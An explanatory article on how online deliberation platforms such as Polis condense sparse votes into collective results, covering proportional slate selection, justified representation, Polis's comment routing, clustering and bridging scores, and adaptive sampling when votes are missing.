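# How AI-mediated deliberation platforms turn many users' views into collective positions

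## What a platform collects and what it must produce

An online deliberation platform is a website where a large group of people discuss a question in writing, each at a time that suits them. Participants read one another's short comments, vote on some of them and can add their own. Software then condenses the comments and votes into a result that takes a few minutes to read, and officials, journalists and participants treat that result as an account of what the group thinks. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have run such consultations. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) found usable data from 271 consultations, with 8.6 million votes in total, on Polis, a widely used open-source platform, and closely related platforms.

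Large consultations produce too much material for anyone to read in full. In one consultation in Warren County, Kentucky, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days, according to its results page, *We Asked. You answered*. Residents submitted 3,940 ideas, according to *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that ran the consultation with a local consultancy. An algorithm therefore has to condense the input, and two algorithms can produce different results from the same votes. Some are a few lines of arithmetic. Others use machine learning to guess missing votes or to sort participants into groups. The newest use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce and assess text, to write the result.

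### The deliberation loop

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The platform collects ideas, then collects participants' attitudes to them, then shows participants the state of the discussion, which prompts new ideas. The organiser often starts the loop with a few comments, but participants are meant to supply most of the content.

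Platforms differ in what they accept as an idea. On Polis, each comment stands alone. The Computational Democracy Project's page *Polis* describes comments as texts of under 140 characters, which the software sends semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass. Other platforms let users refer to an earlier comment and try to improve on it. A platform could also ask for a premise and a conclusion, which would make the later analysis easier but the writing more tedious.

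A platform that collects attitudes must decide which comments each participant sees. It can show everyone the same ranked list, as a search engine does, or show different comments to different people, as Polis does. Polis is more likely to show a comment if it is new, if it might build consensus, or if a vote on it would help show where the participant stands relative to the others (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Earlier votes therefore influence which votes the platform collects next.

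Each participant sees only the comments shown on their own screen, so the summary is their only view of the whole discussion. The summary is also an input to later discussion. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, note that facilitators use a small selection of opinions to prepare the next round and to write reports for decision-makers. If the selection leaves out a minority view, the next round starts without it.

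### Why most of the votes are missing

The platform stores votes in a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each of the $n$ participants and a column for each of the $m$ comments. In the simplest coding, a cell is 1 if the participant approved the comment, 0 if they responded without approving it, and empty if the platform has no vote. Most cells are empty. Grossi gives three reasons: participants come and go, so only some are available at any moment; new comments keep arriving, often after earlier participants have left; and eventually there are too many comments for one person to consider.

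In two consultations, participants left most of the vote table empty. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in the Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing and Uber voted on an average of 10.57 of 197 comments, or about 5%. The Kentucky residents cast about 131 votes each, twelve times as many, but if every idea was open to votes, they had twenty times as many comments to vote on and filled only about 3% of their table.

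Adding participants will not make the vote matrix more complete, because participants also write the comments. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 0.4 comments per participant across 18 Polis datasets. At that rate, a thousand participants would face 400 comments, and someone who voted on 30 of them would fill 7.5% of their row. With ten thousand participants there would be 4,000 comments, and 30 votes would fill under 1%. A longer queue does not lead people to vote more, either. Gelauff found that participants respond to more comments when the number remaining looks achievable.

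Counting a missing vote as disapproval would be a mistake, since a comment submitted late would then look unpopular merely because few people had seen it. Platforms either estimate totals from the votes they have or fill in the missing votes with predictions, which is called imputation. Grossi thinks imputation may be problematic on democratic grounds because it attributes to people attitudes they never expressed.

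### Four kinds of result

A platform can turn this table into a map of opinion groups by placing participants who vote alike close together and then dividing them into clusters. Polis is known for this approach. A platform can instead pick a slate, a small set of $k$ comments to represent the whole discussion. It can compute either one from the votes alone.

The other two kinds of result depend on what the comments mean. One is a set of consistent viewpoints, each made up of comments that a person could accept together without contradiction. Producing these requires information about which comments conflict. The other is one or more new group statements, which an LLM writes to represent the participants' views. Grossi's inventory also includes rankings, which order all the comments instead of selecting a few.

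The slate is the best place to start because the theory of fair treatment is clearest for slates, and much of it also applies to written statements.

### Electing a slate

Halpern and colleagues observe that choosing $k$ comments based on participants' agreements and disagreements is the same problem as electing a committee of $k$ members from approval ballots, with comments as candidates and participants as voters. On an approval ballot, a voter marks every candidate they find acceptable. Voting theorists call this problem approval-based multiwinner voting and have studied it since the nineteenth century.

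The translation loses some information. Lackner and Skowron (2022) point out in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* that an approval ballot does not separate indifference from opposition, so a comment that 40% approve and 60% reject looks the same as one that 40% approve and 60% pass on. A voter also cannot indicate that two candidates belong together, or that they should never both win.

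For now, suppose that the vote matrix is complete. Write $A_i$ for the set of comments that participant $i$ approves and $W$ for the slate. The obvious method is approval voting: count the approvals of each comment and take the top $k$, which maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i \cap W|.$$

However, a majority can fill every place among the comments shown. Halpern and colleagues note that if 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, only comments from the first set appear.

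Suppose three comments must represent twelve participants. Eight participants approve $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the other four approve $b_1$. One of the eight also approves $c$. Approval voting picks $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, which have eight approvals each, so the four have no comment they approve among the three chosen.

Have the four a legitimate complaint? With $k$ places for $n$ participants there is one place for every $n/k$ people, here $12/3 = 4$. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, built their central definition on this threshold. A slate $W$ satisfies justified representation if there is no group $G$ of participants with

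$$|G| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \bigcap_{i \in G} A_i \neq \emptyset, \qquad A_i \cap W = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i \in G.$$

In words, any group that is large enough to fill a place and agrees on some comment must get some representation. The four participants who share $b_1$ are such a group, and the slate $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ leaves them unrepresented, so it fails. Aziz and colleagues proved that approval voting can fail in this way for every $k$ of 3 or more.

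A platform can check a slate quickly by counting, for each comment, the participants who approve it and approve nothing on the slate. The slate fails if any count reaches $n/k$. A platform can also easily find a slate that passes by picking the comment with the most approvals, setting aside everyone who approves it, and repeating among the people who remain, for $k$ rounds in total. If a group of $n/k$ people who all approve the same comment were left at the end, that comment would have had at least $n/k$ supporters in every round. Each round's chosen comment would have had at least as many, so the $k$ rounds would have set aside all $n$ participants, leaving nobody to form the group.

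Justified representation is a weak requirement, though, because it is met for a whole group once one member is represented. If one of the four $b_1$ supporters also approved $a_1$, the slate $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ would pass, even though the other three would still be unrepresented. No method can always meet the stronger requirement that every member of a qualifying group be represented. Lackner and Skowron give a case, again with twelve participants and three places, in which four comments have four supporters each and two of each comment's supporters approve nothing else. Representing everyone would require places for all four comments.

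The requirement can be strengthened in another direction, by giving more to larger groups. Extended justified representation, also due to Aziz and colleagues, applies the same reasoning at every scale. For each whole number $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, and each group $G$ with

$$|G| \ge \ell \cdot \frac{n}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \Bigl|\bigcap_{i \in G} A_i\Bigr| \ge \ell,$$

at least one member $i$ of $G$ must have $|A_i \cap W| \ge \ell$. Taking $\ell = 1$ gives back justified representation. In the example, the eight are twice the threshold and agree on three comments, so at least one of them must approve two items on the slate.

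To reach this standard, a method has to value a participant's first approved item above the second, and the second above the third. Harmonic scoring does so with the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{|A_i \cap W|}\right),$$

where a participant with no approved item adds 0. The rule that picks the slate with the highest total is Proportional Approval Voting, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s.

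The slate $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ scores $8 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13) = 14.67$. Replacing $a_3$ with $b_1$ lowers the score by a third of a point for each of the eight participants, 2.67 in all, and raises it by a full point for each of the four. The new total is 16, the highest any slate can reach.

With these weights, a slate with the highest score cannot leave out a group of $n/k$ people who all approve the same comment. Removing an item from a slate lowers the score by $1/j$ for each participant who approves it, where $j$ is the number of items on the slate that the participant approves. If each item is removed separately, the drops sum to exactly 1 for each participant who approves at least one item. If nobody in the group approves any item on the slate, the drops for all $k$ items therefore sum to at most $n - n/k$, so removing at least one of the items lowers the score by less than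 $n/k$. Adding the group's shared comment in its place raises the score by at least $n/k$, so the swap increases the total. A longer version of the argument shows that the winning slate also satisfies extended justified representation.

Finding the highest-scoring slate is NP-hard, but a local search that keeps swapping comments while the score improves enough still guarantees extended justified representation. The more obvious shortcut, adding comments one at a time by harmonic gain, can fail to provide even plain justified representation when $k$ is 6 or more.

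### Proportional or diverse

Harmonic scoring serves proportionality, the idea that, as *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) puts it informally, x% of the voters should decide on x% of the committee. The eight are two-thirds of the participants and get two of the three places. One could instead want as many people as possible to find something of theirs on the slate. Coverage, also called the Chamberlin–Courant score, measures this as the share of participants who approve at least one item:

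$$\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : A_i \cap W \neq \emptyset \,\}\bigr|.$$

Maximising coverage is also NP-hard, but the procedure above, which picks the most approved comment and sets its supporters aside, always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

Three slates from the example compare as follows.

| Slate | Total approvals | Harmonic score | Coverage | Justified representation | Extended version |
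|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | 24 | 14.67 | 8/12 | fails | fails |
| $a_1, a_2, b_1$ | 20 | 16 | 12/12 | passes | passes |
| $a_1, b_1, c$ | 13 | 12.5 | 12/12 | passes | passes |

Once $a_1$ and $b_1$ are on the slate, everyone has at least one item. The choice of third item then affects only the harmonic score, and by a large amount, because $a_2$ gives a second item to eight people and $c$ gives a second item to one.

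The slate $\{a_1, b_1, c\}$ passes the extended test, even though seven of the eight have only one item, because one participant approves both $a_1$ and $c$. Without that participant's approval of $c$, it would fail. The test considers only the best-served member of each group. But Lackner and Skowron show that it can be applied repeatedly, removing that member each time, so the members of a group entitled to $\ell$ items average at least $(\ell-1)/2$ items each. That minimum is still fairly low, so two slates can both pass and differ a good deal in how proportional they are.

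In the twelve-person example, coverage is only tied between the slates, but in other cases it is highest for a slate that harmonic scoring ranks lower. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three places to fill and 100 voters: 98 approve both $a$ and $b$, one approves only $c$, and one approves only $d$. Coverage is highest for a slate of $c$, $d$ and either $a$ or $b$. That slate has a harmonic score of 100, while a slate of $a$, $b$ and either $c$ or $d$ scores 148.

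Which is better depends on what the slate is for. Lindeboom and colleagues argue for diversity in summaries of deliberation because it is inclusive, shows more people that their input counted, gives a broader picture of opinion, and provides varied ideas for the next discussion. Those are good reasons when the slate is used in another round of discussion, where a third comment from the same camp would probably add little. They are weaker when an official reads the slate as a report on public opinion, because the official cannot tell from $\{a_1, b_1, c\}$ that one comment has eight supporters and another has one.

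In *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) object to coverage even as a measure of diversity, because it counts individuals and ignores the communities they belong to. They argue that a diverse slate should represent many groups without giving larger groups more places. Of the standards developed in work on proportionality, they think only justified representation fits this aim. In the 100-voter case, justified representation gives the two lone voters no claim to a place on the slate.

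The choice of method also affects results on real votes. Halpern and colleagues combined votes from two Reddit forums at opposite ends of American politics and selected 10 of 2,135 comments. Under approval voting, about 25% of voters approved of at most one selected comment, compared with less than 10% under a method based on harmonic scoring. On Polis data, with missing votes filled in by prediction, approval voting did better than they expected, but in 38% of the test problems its slate fell below the level that would certify extended justified representation.

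Lindeboom and colleagues ran a similar comparison for coverage, choosing eight comments from each of their 18 Polis datasets after filling in the missing votes artificially. The better of their two coverage methods scored on average 6.3% higher than approval voting and 8.6% higher than a local search on the harmonic score, so the local search, a proportional method, reached slightly fewer people than approval voting did. The local search can stop before it finds the best slate, which may explain part of the gap, but a platform that wants everyone to find a comment they agree with on the slate should probably not rely on harmonic scoring.

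## How Polis groups participants and picks consensus comments

Polis sorts participants into a few opinion groups, then reports the comments that set each group apart and the comments that every group tends to approve. A majority therefore cannot fill the whole report, as long as the software identifies the minority as a group.

Small and colleagues described the procedure in their 2021 paper for the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis. The software is open source, so Gelauff could compare the description with the code and the records of 119 consultations.

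### Choosing the next comment

Polis shows one comment at a time and draws it at random, with unequal chances. If a comment has $N$ responses so far, of which $A$ are agreements and $P$ are passes, its weight in the draw is

$$\left[\frac{A+1}{N+2}\cdot\left(1-\frac{P+1}{N+2}\right)\cdot(1+E)\cdot\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-N/5}\right)\right]^2.$$

The first factor estimates the approval rate, so participants see comments that people like more often. The next factor shrinks when many people pass. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passing as a hint that a comment is unclear or irrelevant, though its developers still debate whether technical language also leads people to pass when a comment gives expert opinion. $E$ measures how far a single vote on the comment would place someone from the centre of the opinion map, which favours comments that divide people. The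 last factor favours new comments. It is 9 before anyone has voted, 3 after ten votes, and close to 1 after many votes.

The formula isn't derived from a single objective, and Small and colleagues call it somewhat ad hoc. It strongly favors agreement over disagreement. Gelauff calculates that a comment with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of an equally divisive comment with ten disagreements, and that after thirty votes the ratio is 961. As a result, a comment that its first readers disagree with will rarely be shown to anyone else.

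The formula may partly explain why Polis consultations appear to produce so much agreement. Among comments with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff could not tell how much of this is due to the formula. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all comments the same chance of being shown, so comparing consultations from that period with the rest may help answer the question.

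### From votes to a map

Polis codes an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It leaves participants with fewer than seven votes out of its opinion groups, unless they have voted on every comment available to them. A quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few people return for another, so this rule probably excludes a sizeable minority.

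Polis then fills each cell that is still empty with the average of the votes that other people cast on that comment. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, the average is 0.4, so everyone who never saw the comment is assigned 0.4. The average is the single number with the smallest squared error against the votes cast on a comment, but it does not depend on how the participant voted on other comments.

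Every participant is now a point in a space with $m$ dimensions, one for each comment. To draw the points on a screen, Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the flat surface lying closest to all of them. If $x_i$ is participant $i$'s row of votes and $\pi(x_i)$ is the nearest point on the surface, the method minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \pi(x_i) \rVert^2.$$

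The same surface preserves as much of the variation between participants as any two-dimensional picture can.

Principal component analysis begins by subtracting each comment's average from its column, which turns every missing vote that was filled in with that average into a zero. Someone who cast few votes therefore has a row of mostly zeros and appears near the centre of the map, however strong their views. Polis compensates by multiplying each participant's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{m/m_i}$, where $m$ is the total number of comments and $m_i$ is the number that the participant voted on. A person who voted on 25 of 100 comments moves out to twice the distance. Small and colleagues concede that this can move people too far out, because the software tends to show the most divisive comments first and these early votes make people look more extreme than they are.

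### Forming opinion groups

Polis divides the map with k-means, an old and simple clustering method. For a chosen number of groups $K$ (unrelated to the slate size $k$), it looks for the division that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert y_i - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is participant $i$'s position on the map and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $C_j$, meaning the average position of its members. The method assigns everyone to the nearest centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats until nothing changes. Polis does this twice. It first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data that the display needs, and then groups those clusters.

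To choose $K$, Polis tries each value from 2 to 5 and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient. The coefficient compares how close participants are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group. A new value must score best four times in a row before the display changes.

Because the range of possible group counts starts at 2, the procedure cannot find that a population is undivided. It also seldom finds more than two groups, reporting exactly two in 85 of the 114 consultations for which Gelauff had a count. This is partly because each update starts from the positions and centres of the previous one, so the final groups depend on the sequence of updates as well as on the votes. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 consultations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. The new counts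 are not necessarily better, but a reported split into two groups partly reflects the software, and Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

### Typical comments and bridging comments

With the groups in place, Polis goes back to the votes that people actually cast. For a group $g$, a comment $c$ and a type of vote $v$ (agree or disagree), it estimates the chance that a member of the group votes that way:

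$$P_v(g,c) = \frac{1 + N_v(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}.$$

Here $N_v(g,c)$ counts the group's votes of type $v$ on the comment and $N(g,c)$ counts all its votes on it. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when there are no votes, and keep it cautious when there are few. A comment is typical of a group if this chance is much higher inside the group than among everybody else, $\bar g$:

$$R_v(g,c) = \frac{P_v(g,c)}{P_v(\bar g,c)}.$$

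The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* explains that Polis multiplies this ratio by the result of a significance test, so that it does not select a comment because of a large ratio based on a handful of votes. Polis looks for comments that the group distinctively agrees with, and selects ones it distinctively disagrees with only if it finds none.

The search for common ground uses a different score. Bridging means favouring comments that people in every opinion group approve over comments that are only popular overall. Polis does it by multiplying the estimated chances of agreement across the set of groups $G$, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* names the score after the page's title:

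$$\text{consensus}(c) = \prod_{g \in G} P_{\text{agree}}(g,c).$$

Suppose that 100 participants fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and that everyone votes on every comment. Comment X has 95% approval in the large group and 10% in the small one. Comment Y has 65% approval in both. Comment Z has as many approvals as Y, but they are split differently between the groups.

| Comment | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall approval | Product of the two rates | Polis's consensus score | Lower of the two rates |
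|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 78% | 0.095 | 0.128 | 10% |
| Y | 52 (65%) | 13 (65%) | 65% | 0.423 | 0.411 | 65% |
| Z | 45 (56%) | 20 (100%) | 65% | 0.563 | 0.535 | 56% |

X would win a simple vote count, with 78 approvals to Y's 65. Bridging selects Y because hardly anyone in the small group agrees with X, which makes Y's consensus score more than three times as high. X would still appear in the report among the large group's typical comments, because Polis estimates that members of that group are about seven times as likely as the others to agree with it.

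Comment Z shows that a product of approval rates does not always favour equal approval. One more supporter raises the approval rate by 5 percentage points in the group of 20 but by only 1.25 in the group of 80. Z therefore outscores Y, even though only 45 of the 80 people in the large group approve of it. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, explain the product as a count of connections between approvers from opposite groups. Z links $45 \times 20 = 900$ pairs and Y links $52 \times 13 = 676$. Remesh, another deliberation platform, which is also meant to find bridging comments, scores a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group and so ranks Y above Z.

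### Uber in Taiwan and rules for a chatbot

The best-known Polis consultation was about Uber and took place in Taiwan in 2015. It was part of vTaiwan, a process that civic technologists had set up to involve the public in making regulations. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote comments. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated comments, and the software dropped participants who had cast too few votes, leaving 98 comments and 1,238 participants.

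Participants in the vTaiwan process formed two groups, one for Uber and one against, but both wanted insurance for passengers, fair regulation and better taxis. A comment's wording could determine whether both groups accepted it. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. Face-to-face talks followed the online stage, and Blair and colleagues credit Polis with informing Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing. Taiwan later made Polis part of Join, a national participation platform.

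In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to draft principles for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, a training technique that steers a model's behaviour through a written list of principles. They chose it because, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the public can understand and influence written principles more easily than other training methods. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that the organisers asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own.

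The organisers then trained a model on the resulting principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and did equally well on other tasks. This is evidence that a public consultation can produce usable principles. It does not show whether bridging contributed much, because the study compared two lists of principles, not two ways of selecting principles from the same votes.

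Other organisations have since begun to replace Polis's analysis software while keeping its general design. Gelauff reports that Agora and Voxit, the platform used in Finland's national deployment, now compute groups with Red Dwarf, a separate implementation of the Polis procedure. Agora also lets participants choose which comments to read and offers other methods of analysis.

### Disputes over the groups

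Grossi's complaint that imputation credits people with views they never gave applies fully to the map. If 85% of the vote matrix is empty, 85% of the numbers behind the map are averages. Two features of the method partly answer this. The filled cells influence who belongs to which group, but the scores for typical and consensus comments use only real votes. A filled cell also becomes a zero before the analysis starts, so it pulls a participant towards the middle rather than towards a side. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* notes that missing votes do not prevent the algorithms from finding patterns, but these may not be the patterns that complete votes would have shown.

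Polis also records every author as agreeing with their own comment, without asking them. Gelauff tried to predict authors' opinions of their own comments from their earlier votes, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the 6,980 comments he could score. Some of those predictions must be wrong, but a person might well post a view they reject to see how others vote on it.

Another objection is that k-means can put people in groups that fit them badly. It minimises a total, so it will leave a few participants far from their group's centre if that brings many others closer. Grossi doubts that this is a sound objective for a democratic tool. Flattening the votes onto a two-dimensional map adds to the problem. In the Uber consultation, the two axes captured only about 28% of the variation in votes, so participants who were close together on the map could still disagree about a great deal. The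 Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no one right way to find groups, and defends k-means as limited but relatively predictable and easy to interpret. Ease of interpretation is an advantage when the public has to read the result, but predictability is harder to claim because Gelauff could not reconstruct the groups from the exported votes.

Grossi suggests looking at fair clustering, which replaces the k-means objective with ones that protect individuals or groups. A common definition of fairness in that field resembles justified representation. When $n$ participants are divided into $K$ groups, there should be no set of $n/K$ people who are each closer to the same alternative centre than to their nearest existing one. This would rule out some bad divisions but do little for small minorities. With 100 participants and two groups, the threshold is 50 people, so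 the group of 20 in the example would not be entitled to its own centre. That would require five groups, the most that Polis allows. Grossi also proposes looking for fair ways to draw the map, and regards both as open problems.

*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) argues that k-means often makes uneven groups or excludes outliers, and proposes another method, "radial clustering". It cuts the map into slices like a pizza, with an equal number of people in each. The method suits the needs of Kultur Komitee, where participants voted on more than 50 proposed projects and the organisers wanted six discussion groups of six or seven like-minded people. It would describe public opinion poorly, because it places the cuts to make the groups equal in size.

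Polis's report can also be hard to interpret as a position. The software scores comments one at a time and never analyses their text, so the comments typical of a group may contradict one another. Because it ignores the text, however, the software worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that Polis produces a pattern in votes and that "consensus" is the wrong word for it. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one experiment because it saw no substantive connection between the supposed consensus comments. One association's experience is thin evidence about how often this happens, but it shows that people can all approve several comments without having made an agreement. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, says organisers usually hand the results to stakeholders or decision-makers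 for further discussion, which partly addresses this problem.

Probably the most serious problem with bridging is that it protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. Suppose Polis divides the same 100 people, with the same votes, differently, into two groups of 50, each with 40 people from the majority and 10 from the minority. Comment X now has 39 approvals in each group, so the product of its approval rates is 0.61, compared with 0.42 for Y. X now also wins on the bridging score, and the 18 minority members who do not approve it are no longer protected, even though no votes have changed. Under justified representation, 20 people who share a favourite comment have a claim on a slate of five however the algorithm groups them.

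The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its consensus score can vary significantly depending on how participants are grouped. The choice of groups matters even when the groups are sensible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* warns that bridging between left and right could promote politically moderate comments and leave people with other views unrepresented. Gelauff reports that in a randomised trial for a 2024 thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, people felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

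Blair and colleagues would keep bridging and give up the single division into groups. In their approach every comment defines a division of its own, between those who approve it and those who do not, and a comment's bridging score is an average over all these divisions. One version, pairwise disagreement, needs no clustering at all. If $S_c$ is the set of participants who approve comment $c$, and $d_{ij}$ is the share of comments on which participants $i$ and $j$ vote differently, the score is proportional to

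$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,\,j \in S_c} d_{ij}.$$

A comment scores well if many people approve it and those people otherwise disagree. The weakness of this scoring is that the submitted comments determine which divisions count. Twenty near-copies of one comment would make the score count the same division twenty times, and an off-topic comment would add a division unrelated to the question.

Blair and colleagues tested the scores on complete approval votes from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. In 2007, 47% of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and his supporters spanned the political spectrum, but the reconstruction of the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates for bridging. Pairwise disagreement ranked him first. They then hid votes in the pattern that Polis's choice of comments would produce. The ranking by pairwise disagreement stayed roughly the same,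 but when few votes were visible, the Polis ranking correlated negatively with its ranking from complete votes. These elections, with 16 and 12 candidates, are much smaller than a typical consultation, and the reconstruction grouped the voters once instead of updating the groups as votes arrived. But the median Polis dataset in the public library they used contains only 15.5% of possible votes, which is within the range where the Polis ranking became unreliable.

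## Choosing comments when votes are missing, mistaken or changed

Polis fills the empty cells of its vote matrix with averages. Halpern and colleagues instead have the platform choose which comments each participant votes on, so that the votes it collects are enough to elect a fair slate without guessing the missing ones. They treat the task as an election with incomplete ballots, in which participants arrive one at a time and each votes on at most $t$ comments. They ask how many people must take part before the slate is almost certain to be representative.

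### Why a fixed plan of questions does badly

If an organiser decides before voting starts which comments each participant will see, nobody's votes can affect what later participants see. This is an advantage, but a fixed plan can miss information needed to choose a fair slate, even if it measures every comment's approval rate exactly.

Suppose the slate has two places and only three comments have any support. Half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve both comment 2 and comment 3. All three comments have 50% approval, but a fair slate must include comment 1, because its supporters make up $n/k$ of the participants and approve no other comment. A platform that has only the approval rates cannot tell the three apart, and if it picks two at random, it will leave out comment 1 a third of the time. It could avoid this if some participants voted on two of the three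 comments, since their votes would show whether the same people support both.

The organiser does not know in advance which three comments matter, so a fixed plan has to cover a large share of all possible pairs, and the number of pairs grows with $m^2$. Larger slates can require many more queries. For a slate of six, Halpern and colleagues construct a case with seven comments in which every comment has the same approval rate and every pair has the same overlap. Only people who vote on at least three of the seven can reveal which one is indispensable. After a computer search for similar cases, they proved that for some slate sizes a reliable fixed plan needs at least on the order of $m^{11}$ queries, where a query is one person voting on $t$ comments. For the 197 comments in the Uber consultation, $197^{11}$ is about $10^{25}$. The bound omits a constant factor, so this figure is not the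 actual number of people needed, but it is a strong reason to look for an alternative to a fixed plan.

### Swapping comments as votes arrive

The alternative is an adaptive method, in which earlier votes determine which comments later participants see. Halpern and colleagues modify the local search for Proportional Approval Voting, the rule based on harmonic scoring.

The platform starts with any $k$ comments as a provisional slate. It divides the other comments into batches of $t-k$ and shows each batch, along with the whole slate, to a new set of randomly drawn participants. Because they vote on both, the platform can estimate how much each new comment would add to the harmonic score. It adds the comment with the largest gain, drops the one whose removal lowers the score least, and repeats. It stops when no comment would add $1/k$ or more to the average participant's score.

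If the estimates are accurate, this stopping rule guarantees extended justified representation. Suppose the search has stopped, but some group of at least $\ell n/k$ people share $\ell$ approved comments while each of them approves fewer than $\ell$ items on the slate. At least one of their shared comments must be missing from the slate. Adding it would raise each member's score by at least $1/\ell$, and so raise the average over all participants by at least

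$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\ell n}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell}=\frac{1}{k}.$$

The search would therefore not have stopped.

The cost follows from the number of swaps and the accuracy that each one needs. As long as some comment would add $1/k$, the best swap raises the average score by at least $1/k^2$. The average score cannot exceed $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$, which grows like $\log k$, so the search makes at most about $k^2\log k$ swaps. Before each swap it has to go through all the batches, whose number grows with $m$. Estimating gains to within roughly $1/k^2$ takes about $k^4\log m$ people per batch, because halving the error of a sample takes four times as many people. Multiplying these together gives

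$$O(mk^6\log k\,\log m)$$

queries.

This is a large improvement on $m^{11}$, but the guarantee is still impractical. For 500 comments, a slate of five, 20 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure, the full formula requires about 11.6 billion participants, more than the world's population. A weaker guarantee, under which a group must be twice the usual size to claim its places, would require about 34 million.

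The method needs far fewer people on realistic data. Halpern and colleagues built a more efficient version, which reuses votes cast on earlier provisional slates, shows promising comments more often, and swaps comments as soon as the evidence supports it. In tests on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 participants, each casting 20 votes, it reached the level that certifies extended justified representation 83% of the time. In every test it at least guaranteed places to groups a third larger than the usual threshold. The simpler version often fell short with so few people. On the Reddit data, the more efficient version came close to the certifying level with 608 people who each voted on fewer than 1% of the comments.

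Halpern and colleagues needed complete ballots to test against, so they predicted the missing votes. Predicted opinions are probably more regular than real ones, which would make the task easier. A platform using the method would also have to let it determine which comments people see, at least for some participants or some of their votes. The guarantee doesn't cover a late comment if too few people are left to vote on it, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

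### Sampling for coverage

Lindeboom and colleagues ask how many votes a platform needs for high coverage. The greedy method repeatedly adds the comment that reaches the most people not yet covered. With complete ballots, it guarantees $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible coverage, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

The greedy guarantee has a short proof. At any point, the $k$ comments on the best slate would between them close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best coverage, so at least one of them would close $1/k$ of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ rounds the remaining gap is at most

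$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k\le\frac1e$$

of the best coverage. For a slate of five the guarantee is slightly better, at 67%.

Lindeboom and colleagues adapt this method to incomplete votes by sampling. In each round, the platform shows each unchosen comment to $\ell$ randomly drawn participants, in sets that also contain the comments already chosen. For each unchosen comment, it estimates the share of people who approve that comment but none of the chosen ones, then adds the comment with the highest estimate to the slate.

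They count answers, each being one person's vote on one comment, whereas Halpern and colleagues count people. A fixed plan needs on the order of $m^2$ answers to get close to the 63% limit. In Polis data the number of comments grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants, so $m^2$ answers is about as many as asking every participant about every comment. The adaptive method needs on the order of $m$ answers, up to logarithmic factors. In general, no method can succeed with fewer, because a single comment might have all the approvals and the platform would have to ask about each comment to find it.

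The sample size comes from a formula. To reach a fraction $\gamma$ of the 63% limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, the paper sets

$$\ell=\left\lceil\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2mk}{\delta}\right\rceil,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{(1-\gamma)e}{\gamma(e-1)}.$$

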